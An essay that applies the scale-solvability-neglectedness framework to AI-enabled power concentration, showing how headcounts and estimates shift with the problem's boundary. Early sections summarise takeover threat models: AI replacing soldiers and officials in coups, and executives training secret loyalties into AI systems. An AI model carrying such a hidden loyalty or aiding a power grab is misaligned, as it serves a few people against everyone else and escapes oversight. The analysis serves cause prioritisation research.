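# Is AI-enabled power concentration neglected? How the answer depends on where the problem's boundary is drawn

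## What it means to call a problem neglected

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group of people using advanced artificial intelligence to gain great and unchecked power over everyone else. People who choose careers or grants by asking where they can do the most good have begun to become interested in it, partly because so few others work on it. They use "neglectedness" to mean how few people, or how little money, a problem already receives. They count it in a problem's favour because an extra person tends to achieve more when few others are working on the problem.

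Whether this problem is neglected depends on which work one counts. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact, has published one of the few general introductions to it. *Extreme power concentration* says that lots of people work on power concentration generally, in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society. But 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on the kind driven by AI, and even fewer doing so full time.

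Both statements can be true. A judge who strikes down an unlawful decree and an economist who studies wealth taxes both work against concentrated power, even if neither has ever thought about AI. But the two statements lead to different advice. Someone deciding what to work on will find the field crowded, and may do better elsewhere, if they define the problem as concentrated power in general. If they define it as the AI-driven kind, the field is so small that one new person increases its size by two or three percent.

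### How AI could concentrate power

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that coups and invasions need many people too, and that this "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) pointed out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. AI systems able to do all this work would remove the limit. People could also become less necessary without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argued that economies and states have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason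 to keep its citizens healthy, skilled and content.

The worry about AI and power is that a few people will control the best machine labour. Cheap machine labour available to everyone would not concentrate power by itself. But frontier systems are expensive to build, and companies already use some models they have not released. If AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems could speed up work on the next, and the leading developer might pull far ahead of its rivals. Control could also narrow within an organisation. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally, or a company executive might have a secret loyalty trained into an AI system, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

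The likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. Rivals might catch up quickly, and ordinary regulation might spread the gains; 80,000 Hours calls the outcome "far from guaranteed". *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, gives one of the few numerical estimates, about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, and it rests largely on gut estimates.

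### Why neglectedness counts in a problem's favour

The habit of scoring problems this way began among philanthropists. In a 2012 post, *Strategic cause selection*, GiveWell Labs (which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving) complained that big foundations choose their causes "from the heart" and start thinking critically only afterwards. It proposed some tests for a good cause, including a shortage of other strong philanthropists and a shortage of people who could bring the change about without charity, by paying for it or by putting pressure on a government. It also described a donor who avoided global health, reasoning that the Gates Foundation had probably found the best opportunities already. GiveWell Labs thought this partly right, but added that an existing funder's good results can suggest there is room for more.

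Holden Karnofsky turned such tests into a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted that version and developed it with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. 80,000 Hours calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness.

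Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that people take the easiest opportunities first, and gives an example from global health. During the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300. Large funders such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

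80,000 Hours thinks the most plausible model of diminishing returns is a logarithmic curve, where every doubling of effort achieves the same amount. Going from 10 workers to 20 then does as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The effect of one extra worker is inversely proportional to the number already there, so with ten times the resources in place, progress is roughly ten times harder.

The same guide says that returns can increase, rather than diminish, when fewer than 100 people work on an issue, and only a few dozen work on AI-enabled power concentration. Early entrants may spend much of their time finding out what the problem is. Under Hadshar's announcement of her profile, *New 80k problem profile*, a commenter from Coefficient Giving predicted "rough going for the first 50 people in this area", with much scoping work still to do, but still wanted ten times as many people working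 on it. The first recruits may therefore achieve less than the logarithmic curve would imply, but they may also make later recruits more useful.

A field may be neglected because nobody can do much there, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats neglect as a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Lead poisoning seems to be one of those cases. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a rewritten version of the 2012 post, lead poisoning kills over 1.5 million people a year but drew only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding until 2024, while diseases with a similar burden, such as malaria and tuberculosis, drew a hundred times more. Coefficient Giving still finds that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it now gives importance more weight than it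 once did and will work on a crowded cause if the cause is important enough.

### The three factors and how they multiply

In the quantitative version each factor is a ratio:

- scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

The units are chosen so that they cancel. The percentage of the problem solved is on the bottom of the scale ratio and on the top of the solvability ratio, and the percentage increase in resources drops out in the same way between solvability and neglectedness. Hence:

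scale × solvability × neglectedness = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that solving 1% of a problem would give people 500 more years of healthy life, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of the problem. If 50 people already work on it, one more person increases resources by 2% and adds 500 × 0.1 × 2 = 100 years of healthy life. If 5,000 people already work on it, one more increases resources by 0.02% and adds one year. The difference comes entirely from the number of people already working on the problem, since its size and its response to a given percentage increase are the same in both cases.

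In the formula, neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar enlarges the field. The everyday word "neglected" suggests that nobody is doing anything. The essay *Effective Altruism*, on the blog Thing of Things, warns against that reading and defines neglectedness as how much good an additional person would do. That is close to how people use the term in conversation, but in the formula that quantity is the product of all three factors.

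An estimate of neglectedness also depends on whose work is counted. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, which is work by people consciously trying to solve the problem. It leaves out indirect effort, which is work done for other reasons that happens to help. In its example, few institutes set out to prevent the causes of ageing, but most of the progress so far has probably come from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours accounts for indirect effort when it assesses solvability, because doubling the small direct field will solve less of the problem if outsiders have already tried many of the promising approaches.

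The same applies to power concentration. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that existing work against concentrated power, such as antitrust, is "relevant and helpful" to the AI case. If that work helps a lot, counting only the few dozen people who work directly on the problem overstates how much the next person could add, unless the solvability estimate is lowered to compensate.

### Putting a number on crowdedness

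80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale so that it can compare problems that differ by factors of thousands. Two points on the scale mean a tenfold difference, and adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. The score for neglectedness is called the "crowdedness score", although a high score means an uncrowded problem.

| Crowdedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
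|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or less |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

Another column counts active supporters, from 1,000 or fewer up to a billion. If the columns give different scores, the lowest one applies, because that column is where most of the resources are. 80,000 Hours is reluctant to give very high scores. Even obscure problems usually get some attention, so unless it has searched thoroughly, it assumes that at least $1 million is going to any problem.

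For staff numbers between the rows, the score is 12 − 2 × log₁₀(staff). If "a few dozen" means 36 people, they score about 8.9, while a field of 100,000 people scores 2. The gap of 6.9 points corresponds to a workforce about 2,800 times as large. One recruit adds 2.8% to the smaller workforce and 0.001% to the larger. The 100,000 is an illustrative round number for a large field, not a headcount.

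Uncertainty about the small number affects the score far less than the choice between the small number and the large one. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI put the full-time workforce at "perhaps a dozen people". A workforce of twelve would give a score of 9.8, less than a point above the score for 36.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference of four points or more between two problems' total scores, and regards a difference of three or fewer as a close call. A shift of 6.9 points would therefore settle most comparisons if scale and solvability stayed the same, but a wider problem also contains more harm to prevent, and a thousand extra people would solve a smaller share of it.

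### Four ways to count the field

Whether a problem is neglected therefore depends heavily on its boundary, the rule for which work and which harms count as part of it. Four boundaries for AI-enabled power concentration are worth distinguishing, from broad to narrow. The widest count includes all work against authoritarianism and economic inequality, whether or not it concerns AI. The technology count covers work on the power of technology companies, on digital repression and on the political effects of AI now in use, such as the campaigns against the AI industry's power that AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* proposes. The AI-specific count covers only work on the risk that advanced AI will let a small group take extreme power or make its power permanent. The single-route count covers work on one path to that outcome, such as the coups that Davidson and colleagues analysed or the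 secret loyalties that might make a coup possible.

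## What redrawing the boundary does to the calculation

Moving a problem's boundary changes both how many people count as working on it and how much is at stake. Narrowing "concentrated power" to the AI-driven kind removes nearly the whole workforce from the count, but it also removes every coup, rigged election and monopoly in which AI plays no part. The narrow problem looks more worth working on only if the workforce shrinks by a larger proportion than the stakes do. Even then, some of the people outside the boundary may be helping with the problem inside it.

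### What one more worker is worth

Under logarithmic returns, one more worker does this much good:

kV ÷ R

V, the stakes, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. R is the effort already going into it, measured here in full-time workers. The constant k is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve. If doubling the workforce would solve a tenth of the problem, k is about 0.14. V, k and 1/R correspond to scale, solvability and neglectedness.

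Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at a formula of this form without setting out to reproduce the three factors. He was studying problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. His simplified model assumes that effort achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold, which solves the problem. Someone with no idea where the threshold lies should think it about as likely to fall between 10 and 20 workers as between 1,000 and 2,000. Every doubling then has the same chance of success, so the chance that one extra worker makes the difference is proportional to 1/R.

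His worked example was nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times its present level. On those assumptions, an extra dollar produces about $22 of benefit.

Work against concentrated power covers many problems. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns to such a field are still roughly logarithmic if the difficulties of its problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and the easy problems are about as valuable as the hard ones. Solving the problems at each tenfold step up in difficulty then takes ten times as much work and does about the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns*, offered supporting data from drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research.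 But he expected the approximation to break down near the beginning or end of a field, and work on AI-enabled power concentration is near its beginning.

### A broad problem is an average of its parts

Suppose a broad problem has stakes V_B and a workforce R_B, and that it divides into parts, each with its own stakes V_i and workforce R_i. For now, let k be the same everywhere. If new workers spread themselves across the parts as existing workers have, a fraction R_i/R_B of them joins part i, where each is worth kV_i/R_i. Adding up over all the parts gives

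Σ (R_i/R_B) × (kV_i/R_i) = k × ΣV_i ÷ R_B = kV_B/R_B

The R_i cancel, leaving the formula for the broad problem. The broad problem's figure is therefore the average of its parts' figures, weighted by the effort each part receives.

Take a case where 100,000 people work against concentrated power of all kinds, 50 of them work on the AI-driven kind, and the AI-driven kind accounts for 10% of the stakes. Every one of these inputs is illustrative. The AI part has 10% of the stakes and 0.05% of the effort, so an extra worker there is worth 200 times the average. The other 99,950 people share 90% of the stakes, so an extra worker among them is worth about 0.9 times the average. The two figures average back to one:

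(0.05% × 200) + (99.95% × 0.9) ≈ 1

A person who joins the 50 people working on AI-enabled power concentration does the same amount of good whether we treat that work as its own field or as a small part of the study of tyranny. But only the narrow figure shows that work in this small part is worth far more than the average across the broad field.

Part of a problem has more at stake per worker than the whole only if its share of the stakes exceeds its share of the workers. If 50 of 100,000 workers are on it, it needs more than 0.05% of the stakes. If workers were spread in proportion to the stakes, every part would have the same stakes per worker, and redrawing the boundary wouldn't give any part an advantage. So if a narrow problem appears to have a large advantage, either the existing workforce is badly distributed or the larger workforce is already helping in ways the count missed.

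80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as combating malaria does next to global health, because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with that finding, but says that comparing narrow problems with broad ones can mislead, and that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. AI-enabled power concentration is also a narrow problem that people picked out because it looked promising, so the fair comparison is with other such problems, like malaria, rather than with whole fields like global health.

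The average also assumes that new workers spread across the field at random. Lizka (2025), in *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, observes that a broad field makes slower progress this way than if new effort goes where it is most useful. If everyone knew that new effort would go to the single best part of the field, Lizka would assess only that part. A person choosing a job is close to this second case because they can pick which part to work on, while someone giving unrestricted money to a large human rights organisation gets something nearer the average.

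If k differs between parts, kV/R still averages in the same way, but averaging k and V separately and then multiplying them can give a badly wrong answer. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, imagines a coin toss that decides whether you get a practically impossible puzzle that pays $1,000 or a trivially easy one that pays $1. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about a half, gives an expected win of about $250. The true figure is under a dollar, because the large prize comes only with the impossible puzzle. Separate averages likewise overstate the value of work on a broad problem if its most important parts are also its least solvable.

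### When general work carries over

The advantage of 200 assumes that the other 99,950 people contribute nothing to the AI part. Let s be the carry-over fraction: how much one unit of general work helps with the AI-specific problem, compared with one unit of work aimed at it. If R_N is the number of direct workers on the narrow part, the effective effort on it is

R_N + s(R_B − R_N)

and one more direct worker is worth kV_N divided by that sum. The average for the broad problem stays at kV_B/R_B, because 1% more of every kind of work still means 1% more effective effort on every part. With the same illustrative inputs, the advantage changes as follows.

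| Carry-over fraction s | Effective effort on the AI part, in workers | Value of one more direct worker, relative to the broad average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.05% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 150 | 67 |
| 1% | 1,050 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 5,048 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10,045 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 20,040 | 0.5 |

A carry-over of one part in two thousand is enough to halve the advantage, since 99,950 people at that rate do as much for the AI part as the 50 direct workers. At 1%, most of the advantage has gone. It disappears at about 10%, which is also the AI part's share of the stakes, and this is no coincidence. If v is the part's share of the stakes and r its share of the effort, the advantage ends when

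s = (v − r) ÷ (1 − r)

and when r is tiny this is almost exactly v. So with few direct workers, the advantage disappears when the carry-over fraction reaches the part's share of the stakes.

This makes the precise headcount less important. If 12 people rather than 50 work directly on the AI part, the advantage with no carry-over rises from 200 to 833. At 1% carry-over it rises only from 9.5 to 9.9, because general work supplies nearly all the effective effort in either case. The share of the stakes assigned to the AI part matters far more. Someone who thinks AI will be the main route to tyranny from now on, and so assigns it half of the stakes, gets an advantage of 48 at 1% carry-over. Someone who assigns it 1% gets slightly less than the broad average, so the two could disagree about whether the next recruit should join the small field even if they agreed on every headcount.

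The formula also treats general and direct work as substitutes, so that useful general work always leaves less for specialists to do. But the two sometimes reinforce each other. A rule against secret loyalties in AI systems is worth more in a country whose courts would enforce it, so general work that strengthens the courts raises the value of adding another specialist. The size of s and how much it varies between kinds of general work are empirical questions.

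### Counting direct effort and correcting for the rest

80,000 Hours can leave indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and allow for it in solvability without changing the result. At 1% carry-over, adding 10% to the direct workforce means five more people, but it raises effective effort by only about 0.5%. A given percentage increase in direct workers therefore solves about 1/21 as much of the problem as it would if the 50 were working alone. Dividing the advantage of 200 by 21 gives 9.5, the same answer as before. 80,000 Hours also allows people to count a weighted measure of all effort, and expects roughly the same result if they use it for both neglectedness and solvability. Counting indirect effort in neglectedness and also lowering solvability for it penalises the small field twice for the same outside help, while doing neither overstates the field's value.

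Its example of ageing shows how large the correction can be. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of global ill health, and it looks almost entirely neglected if only direct effort is counted. But general biomedical researchers also answer related questions and develop methods that ageing researchers can use, so doubling the direct field would far less than double the total effort relevant to ageing. Ageing may also be hard in its own right, as many scientists believe, which is a separate reason to lower estimates of its solvability.

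This method's weakness is that it puts the correction in the solvability score. 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest factor to score, because it requires a forecast, and says that indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weigh. On its solvability scale, which runs only from 0 to 8, a 21-fold correction takes off 2.6 points, and the correction at 10% carry-over, about 200-fold, takes off 4.6. A reader who sees a high neglectedness score and a middling solvability score cannot tell whether the assessor made a deduction of this size.

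Today's headcount can also mislead when a field is about to grow. 80,000 Hours has no general method for problems that will attract much more effort later, beyond avoiding extreme neglectedness scores and considering where resources are heading. Lizka recommends extra care with future challenges that are gaining attention and with problems that AI systems will soon be able to work on.

### How far solvability can vary

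The worked example kept k equal, so the same percentage increase in effort would solve the same share of the AI part as of, say, electoral reform. Real problems differ in solvability, also called tractability, but Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that they differ less than people suppose.

Kwa takes as a baseline a problem where doubling the resources solves an expected 10%. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. Kwa thinks most problems that people could solve even in theory are easier than that. For example, with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost completely solved by one doubling, but problems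 that tractable are rare among those that are also large and neglected. That leaves a range of about a hundredfold, compared with the ten thousandfold range that the 80,000 Hours scale allows.

Cotton-Barratt had reached a similar view from his own model, in which tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work success might take. Suppose one problem might need up to a hundred times the effort so far and another up to a million times, and both have the same chance of eventual success. The second could take ten thousand times as much work as the first, but its k would still be a third of the first's.

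Both arguments have exceptions. Tractability can be close to zero if a problem is impossible, as with perpetual motion, or if nobody has a plan, which is how Kwa explains the lack of research on teleportation. The argument also fails where returns are far from logarithmic. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish takes about the same effort per load from start to finish, so a newcomer's usefulness depends little on how many people are already hauling.

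Kwa's range limits how much unequal solvability alone can change the answer to the boundary question. If the AI part were a hundred times less solvable than the general work, its advantage with no carry-over would fall from 200 to about 2, which still favours it. But the effects of solvability and carry-over multiply, so with 1% carry-over, being ten times less solvable would leave the AI part only about 5% above the average. A tenfold difference is plausible because the general field can use tested methods such as lawsuits and election monitoring, while the small AI field is still working out what to recommend.

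Kwa's range assumes that "resources" means everything going into the problem, so it cannot be combined with a count of direct effort alone. If general workers supply 10,000 workers' worth of effective effort and specialists supply 50, doubling the specialists increases total resources by only about 0.5%, and solvability measured against direct effort may lie far outside the range. An estimate that counts only the 50 specialists and assumes that tractability "doesn't vary much" fails to correct for this difference.

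### Mismatched boundaries

Scale and neglectedness have to describe the same problem, as 80,000 Hours says explicitly, because what matters is their ratio. In the worked example, the correct calculation divides the AI part's stakes by its 50 specialists, which gives 200 times the broad average if there is no carry-over. Dividing the harm from all tyranny and inequality by those 50 specialists gives 2,000 times the average, which is ten times too high. The reverse error is to divide the AI part's stakes by all 100,000 people who work against concentrated power. That gives a tenth of the average and makes the small field look like a poor career choice.

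Lizka illustrates the inflating error with "improving institutional decision-making", a cause that some people in effective altruism have promoted. An assessor might imagine how much better the world would be if its key institutions were saner, but count only the people who use that label for their work, leaving out everyone else who makes institutions saner. This happens most easily when a problem has unclear boundaries, and when the assessor knows one professional network well and others badly. Both conditions hold for AI-enabled power concentration, since people can describe its harms as the loss of democracy, while the headcount comes from a small circle of organisations that know one another.

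Lizka proposes starting from the work one intends to count, defining the problem by what that work could achieve, and reducing the stakes to match. An assessor who counts only researchers on AI-enabled coups should then count only the harm that such research could prevent. Narrowing the problem is legitimate when the stakes are narrowed with it. For example, if nuclear risk in general attracts reasonable investment but nuclear winter attracts little, one can assess "mitigating the harms of a potential nuclear winter" as a separate problem with its own stakes.

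Widening a boundary can inflate a score too. Lizka calls one way this happens a "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose the problem is vaccinating 100 particular people, and the assessor adds 100,000 more in an active war zone who are extremely hard to reach. The stakes rise a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes because almost nobody is trying to reach the added people. If the assessor then applies Kwa's rule and lowers tractability by at most a hundredfold, the cause looks ten times better, although the next dollar would still go towards vaccinating the same people as before. An estimate for AI-enabled power concentration could go wrong in the same way if its stakes included the just government of every future civilisation, but the proposed work was a set of reporting rules for AI companies.

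### Fields with almost nobody in them

As R approaches zero, kV/R grows without limit. Taken literally, the first person to work on any problem at all would do an infinite amount of good. A simple repair is to add a constant to the denominator:

kV ÷ (R0 + R)

The first worker is then worth kV/R0, which is finite, and R0 makes almost no difference once R is much larger than it. If R0 is 50, for illustration, the AI part's advantage with 50 workers and no carry-over falls from 200 to 100. The carry-over formula has the same form, with s(R_B − R_N) in place of R0. If general work helps even slightly, a field with no specialists has already received some effort, so the value of its first specialist is not infinite.

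Under the repaired formula, each worker is still less useful than the one before. In a new field the opposite may be true for a while, because of the work needed to set it up. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, had looked into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first thought it an advantage that almost nobody worked on either, but later saw a disadvantage too. The first people in such a field have to build up knowledge from scratch, start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Someone who supports suicide hotlines can fund an existing organisation and learn from experienced people. Šimčikas considered this only a minor argument against new causes, since what people learn from trying one may outweigh it.

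A commenter on Kwa's post gave a more extreme case. When COVID emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would plainly not have produced one for billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. The commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", an assumption to drop when one knows something about the problem's structure. Another commenter had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and could not find any organisation working on it to fund.

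The formal version of the framework can accommodate all of this. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* points out that the returns curve can take any shape, including one where diminishing returns begin only beyond a threshold. According to EA Forum, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have gone further and replaced neglectedness with "leverage", a factor that also covers constant and increasing returns. But a headcount alone does not justify a conclusion. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) makes the general point that the number of people or dollars in a field is easy to measure but matters only as a proxy for how good the remaining opportunities are, and the curve that connects them differs between fields in scale and shape.

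The size of the added investment also matters. One commenter on Šimčikas's post proposed measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size, since set-up costs may use up a small investment but not a large one. A single recruit and a foundation able to pay for thirty could then reach different conclusions about whether the same field is neglected. Set-up costs also depend on what newcomers can reuse from other fields. Šimčikas thought that animal advocates could reuse their experience of lobbying legislators for baitfish, but not their campaigns against well-known companies, because the bait trade has no such companies. A large general field can therefore lower the set-up costs of a small one, even while using up some of the best opportunities.

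## Whether problems are the right thing to compare

The calculations so far work only if a problem has a boundary and the people working inside it can be counted. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution. Some critics go further and think that scoring whole problems is a mistake, and that people choosing a job or a grant should compare particular pieces of work instead. If they are right, it matters much less whether AI-enabled power concentration is its own field or part of a larger one.

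### Drawing the edge to suit the answer

A researcher trying to detect secret loyalties in AI systems is working on a problem that hardly anyone else works on. She could just as accurately be said to work on preventing AI-enabled coups, on AI safety or on the defence of democracy, and each of these problems has more people working on it than the one before. Her work is the same under every description, and the three-factor formula has no rule for choosing between them.

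Comparing problems becomes uninformative if any set of work can count as a problem area. Someone could gather the thousand best person-years of work that could be done anywhere in the world, whatever their subject, and call the set "the most important problem". The name would be correct by definition, but it wouldn't help anyone, because the hard part is finding out which work belongs in the set.

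Regrouping can distort an argument without anyone lying. A sceptic might object that most work on AI and power is commentary that changes nothing. A supporter can answer that the problem really means technical work against coups, then later, when raising money, widen the definition again to include surveillance, monopolies and elections. The sceptic can also distort the argument by judging the whole field by its weakest projects. The two might agree about every project and still disagree about the field. That people could argue this way does not show that they do, in the dispute over AI and political power or anywhere else.

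Jakob Lohmar suggests that there may be no fundamental difference between a cause and an intervention. Dividing causes more and more finely might eventually produce what most people would call interventions. Lohmar was commenting on an estimate that 89% of the prioritisation work at ten organisations, most of them linked to effective altruism, compares options within a cause, while 9% compares causes with one another. He pointed out that dividing causes more finely would make more of the same work count as comparing causes.

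For example, the estimate puts all five of 80,000 Hours' full-time-equivalent researchers in the "within a cause" group because the organisation had decided to concentrate on AI. Without that decision, about three of the five would have counted as comparing causes. But if AI-enabled coups and the welfare of digital minds are separate causes, some of the five may still be comparing causes.

### Comparing problems through their best solutions

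An assessor can sometimes dismiss a problem without looking at individual solutions, when the same objection applies to all of them. For instance, others might solve the problem anyway, or it might be too small to be worth any effort. If it became clear that AI systems could never replace soldiers, officials and engineers, an assessor could dismiss most work on AI-enabled coups without reading the proposals.

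Ranking the problems that are left is harder. Scoring a problem's solvability means estimating how much of it a doubling of effort would solve, and that estimate seems to depend on some idea of what the extra people would do. Someone trying to do as much good as possible would base it on the best thing those people could do. So "AI-enabled power concentration is more pressing than malaria" is shorthand for a claim about the best known ways of working on each.

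This is awkward for young fields. Malaria has been studied in decades of trials, so an assessor can look up what a bednet achieves. If the assessor knows of no comparable project against AI-enabled coups, the problem gets a low score, people move on, and nobody does the search that might have found one. A low solvability score could mean that little can be done, or only that a few dozen people have looked so far. An assessor can also score a problem too high by imagining an excellent project that nobody could carry out.

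*The case against "EA cause areas"* (2021) compares problem areas to a low-resolution map, on which a high but narrow peak can disappear. It suggests that more people should try working in unfashionable areas and report what they find, because the value of working in an area is often hard to see from outside. It concedes, though, that donors who know of no unusual opportunity will probably achieve more by giving to established causes.

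### What a headcount adds

If the best solution is what matters, the number of people already working on a problem may matter less. Arepo, a contributor to the EA Forum, argues in *Against neglectedness* that this number has far too much influence. 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year among the arguments against working on the problem. Arepo found this strange, since few entrepreneurs would avoid an industry because a lot of money had just gone into it.

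Part of Arepo's case is that the formula's middle terms cancel, so one could replace "percentage increase in resources" with the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones* and get the same answer. The terms cancel in any chain of conversions, but such a chain is still useful if its links are easier to estimate than the final answer. Nobody has found a regularity that would help estimate the links for dragons, but there may be one for resources. 80,000 Hours replied to a draft that its solvability factor is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity for each percentage change in another. If elasticities differ between problems by a factor of a hundred at most, as Kwa argues, while workforces differ by factors of thousands, then headcount carries a lot of information.

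Defining tractability as the share of a problem that the next dollar would solve also removes the need for a headcount. Neglect is then one influence on tractability, alongside political opposition, financial incentives and the number of parties who have to cooperate. Suppose a team of five would need two years to draft a rule against secret loyalties in military AI, and would have a 2% chance of getting a government to adopt a rule that it would not otherwise have adopted. The value of those ten person-years is 2% of the value of the rule, which can be calculated without estimating the size of the whole problem or the number of people working on it. Other people's efforts still matter, because they affect whether the government would have adopted the rule anyway.

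For much of the work on AI and power, a figure like that 2% would be little better than a made-up number. It is then reasonable to start with the ratio of stakes to effort and ask whether any other factor is bad enough to reverse the ranking. Opposition deserves particular attention, because the people this work would restrain may have the means and the motive to resist it.

Neglect can also raise a problem's score on all three factors. A problem may still be large because nobody has worked on it, and it may look easy because nobody has tried the obvious solutions. Someone who gives points for scale, solvability and neglectedness then counts neglect three times. To avoid this, one can ask how large and how solvable the problem would be if as many people worked on it as on the problems it is compared with.

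### How fast returns fall

Arepo's stronger objections concern how quickly additional people become less useful, which the logarithmic rule fixes in advance. A large problem contains more easy tasks than a small one, so those tasks should take longer to run out. For example, building a robust system of global governance involves far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so the thousandth person working on governance should have more easy tasks left to do.

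Arepo would estimate the rate from each field's own history. If R is the effort so far and D is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly returns fall, the next worker contributes

(R + 1)^D − R^D

If D is 0.5, an illustrative value, a worker who joins 100,000 others contributes about 1/45 as much as one who joins 50. Under logarithmic returns, the fraction is 1/2,000. This difference would matter a great deal for the widest count, which includes all work against authoritarianism and inequality. But Arepo admits that estimating D is "easier said than done", and for a field as varied as the defence of democracy, any choice between 1/45 and 1/2,000 would be close to a guess.

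Arepo also describes "clustered value" problems, where work achieves almost nothing until the last piece is in place. If a vaccine needs a fixed amount of work, every hour is equally necessary, so people who join late contribute as much as people who join early. Cotton-Barratt's threshold model partly answers this, because returns in it are still logarithmic when nobody knows where the threshold is. Arepo's conclusion therefore holds best where people know roughly how much work is needed, as with a treaty that takes effect once four particular governments sign, where the third signature is worth as much as the first.

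Headcounts also add together people who work toward opposite goals. In climate policy, some activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it, and every recruit to either side makes the problem look less neglected. A broad count of people working on AI and power could likewise include both a campaigner for a powerful national AI regulator and one who fears giving any government that much control.

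In some fields, returns rise for a while. Donny Feng gives the example of solar power, which dominated the record $386 billion invested in renewable energy in the first half of 2025 but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More solar power encourages investment in storage and grid connections, which makes the next panel more useful. Feng expects something similar with standards such as AI safety laws, which become more effective as more places adopt them. But Feng accepts that money in a well-funded field is more likely to duplicate what others would have done anyway.

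*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* defends the formal version of the framework but warns against looking only at the next unit of effort. That would be a "greedy algorithm", which always takes the best immediate step and so can miss a route that starts badly and improves. Forecasting the whole curve of returns to effort would be better, but the post accepts that people rarely know its shape, so the greedy method combined with intuition is usually the best available.

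In the comments on Arepo's essay, 80,000 Hours accepted that objections like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but did not think they reversed the order. That seems about right for headcounts in general. A gap of a few thousandfold between two workforces is strong evidence even if returns fall more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies, but any advantage inferred from a fivefold gap could easily come from the choice of returns curve.

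### Which people, and which money

A headcount treats workers as interchangeable, but Arepo thinks a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and would therefore assess pairings of a person with a cause. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already includes personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. *The case against "EA cause areas"* treats neglectedness as a special case of comparative advantage, because in a field that nobody else will enter, your advantage is your willingness to enter it. A gifted cancer researcher may have a larger advantage in a very crowded field. By the same reasoning, an experienced election lawyer might do more good by staying in election law than by becoming the fifty-first specialist in AI-enabled coups.

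Money and people are not interchangeable either. A comment on Arepo's essay proposed combining them with a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

effective resources = money^0.5 × people^0.5

Doubling both money and people doubles effective resources, but doubling the money alone raises them by only 41%. The comment proposed combining them this way to capture cases where extra funding makes the next recruit more valuable. Under logarithmic returns, though, extra money makes each new worker more productive but also moves the field to a point where additional resources add less value, and the two effects cancel exactly. The value of one more worker is kV ÷ 2T, where T is the number of people in the field, so it doesn't depend on the amount of money.

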